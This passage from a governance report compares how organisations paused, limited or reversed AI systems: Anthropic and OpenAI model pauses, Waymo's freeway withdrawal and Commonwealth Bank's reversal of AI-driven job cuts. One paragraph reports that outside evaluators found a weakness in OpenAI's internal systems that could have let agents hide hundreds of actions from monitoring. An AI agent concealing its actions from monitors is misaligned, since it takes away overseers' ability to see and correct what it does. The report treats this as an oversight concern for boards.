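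Directors may also need help from someone who does not report to the chief executive. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff similar access to its premises and researchers to what an employee has, and Anthropic's board could ask them to brief it directly. Their independence is limited because METR relies on the company's voluntary cooperation. Mowshowitz also doubts that companies have given evaluators everything they promised.

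Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A director could ask for that verification before accepting that the problem is fixed.

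### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that a week later the cars were still running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

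This limit worked well because software can tell whether a route includes a freeway, so Waymo could keep its cars away from similar places before it knew what had gone wrong. The limit also returned Waymo to a service it had experience running, since it had carried passengers on city streets for years before offering freeway trips. The insurer would have the same advantage if it went back to letting its agent pay only small claims.

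Passengers could still take a slower route in the same car or travel with a human driver. Waymo probably lost some customers and income because of the longer journeys, although neither the number of affected trips nor the lost revenue appears to be public. The state and the company both restricted the cars, so no opposition was strong enough to undo the limit in its first week.

The restriction may also have made some passengers less safe. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, passengers who switched to an ordinary taxi would face more danger. But the overall average doesn't show how the cars behave at a closed construction site, where they had just gone wrong several times. Similarly, an insurer could have good reason to stop an AI agent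 from handling flood claims even if the agent is more accurate than its human assessors overall.

This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its board should ask whether the two pauses had related causes, because if they did, the company may have restarted too early the first time. By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

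Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that an organisation can restrict a working AI process while most of the service continues. It is much weaker evidence about a full stop. If Waymo had to take every car off the road, it could not quickly hire enough drivers for half a million rides a week, and its passengers would depend on other companies.

### Commonwealth Bank's restored jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to handle incoming calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

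On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The bank's original claim deserved a closer look. If one person answers 40 calls a day (an assumption for illustration), or 200 a week, then 2,000 calls a week is work for ten people, but the bank planned to cut 45. This rough estimate does not prove the bank was wrong, because calls vary in length and the 45 may have had other duties. But a director could have made it in a minute and asked why the bank planned to cut the other 35 jobs.

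The bank reversed its decision to remove people but does not appear to have switched off the voice system. It therefore rebuilt its fallback, which is only one part of reversing an AI process, and did not have to restore old software or trace thousands of past decisions. Overtime and team leaders covered the shortage in the meantime, though the union's account suggests that this strained staff.

The reversal was also quick and cheap because it came within about a month, when the employees still knew the work, and because 45 jobs is a tiny share of the bank's workforce. The extra wages were probably small compared with the damage to the bank's reputation, for which there is no published estimate. If the bank had waited two years, many of the 45 would have found other jobs, and it would have had to recruit and train replacements. The insurer could not do the same because it has already let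 assessors leave without replacing them.

The union's political pressure was useful here because it forced the bank to correct a mistake that managers had missed or played down. The union could do this partly because its members were answering the calls and knew how many there were. A board can check a claim that AI has made staff unnecessary by asking those staff what they see and comparing a few months of call records before anyone leaves.

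### The four cases compared

The table groups Anthropic's delay with OpenAI's shelved model because both developers stopped before customers depended on the result. No organisation in the four cases had to switch off an AI process it had relied on for years and handle the full volume of work without it. Most of the costs are also missing because the companies did not publish them.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's delay and GPT-6.1 Astra | Waymo | Commonwealth Bank |
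|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type** | Forced pause | Voluntary pause | Limit | Reversal of job cuts |
| **Who decided** | US government; Anthropic extended it to all users | The developers | California; Waymo extended it nationwide | The bank, under pressure from a union |
| **Notice** | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers | The developers chose the timing | None reported | Weeks of dispute |
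| **Time to take effect** | Under five hours | None needed; neither the training run nor the release had begun | Within days | About a month after the cuts were announced |
| **Fallback** | Opus 4.8 and other older models | Smaller-scale research; existing models | City routes; human drivers | The same 45 staff, with overtime and team leaders meanwhile |
| **Operational disruption** | Customers had to switch models; no measured losses | Little for customers | No freeway rides; city service continued | Rising calls and overtime, according to the union |
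| **Financial disruption** | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published; probably small |
| **Political disruption** | Anthropic objected but complied | None that undid either decision | None that undid the limit in its first week | The union forced the reversal; the bank apologised |
| **How it ended** | Fable 5 returned after 19 days with tighter filters | Training due in January or later; GPT-6.2 Astra released in November | Freeway rides still suspended on 18 November | Staff could keep their jobs; the voice system apparently stayed |
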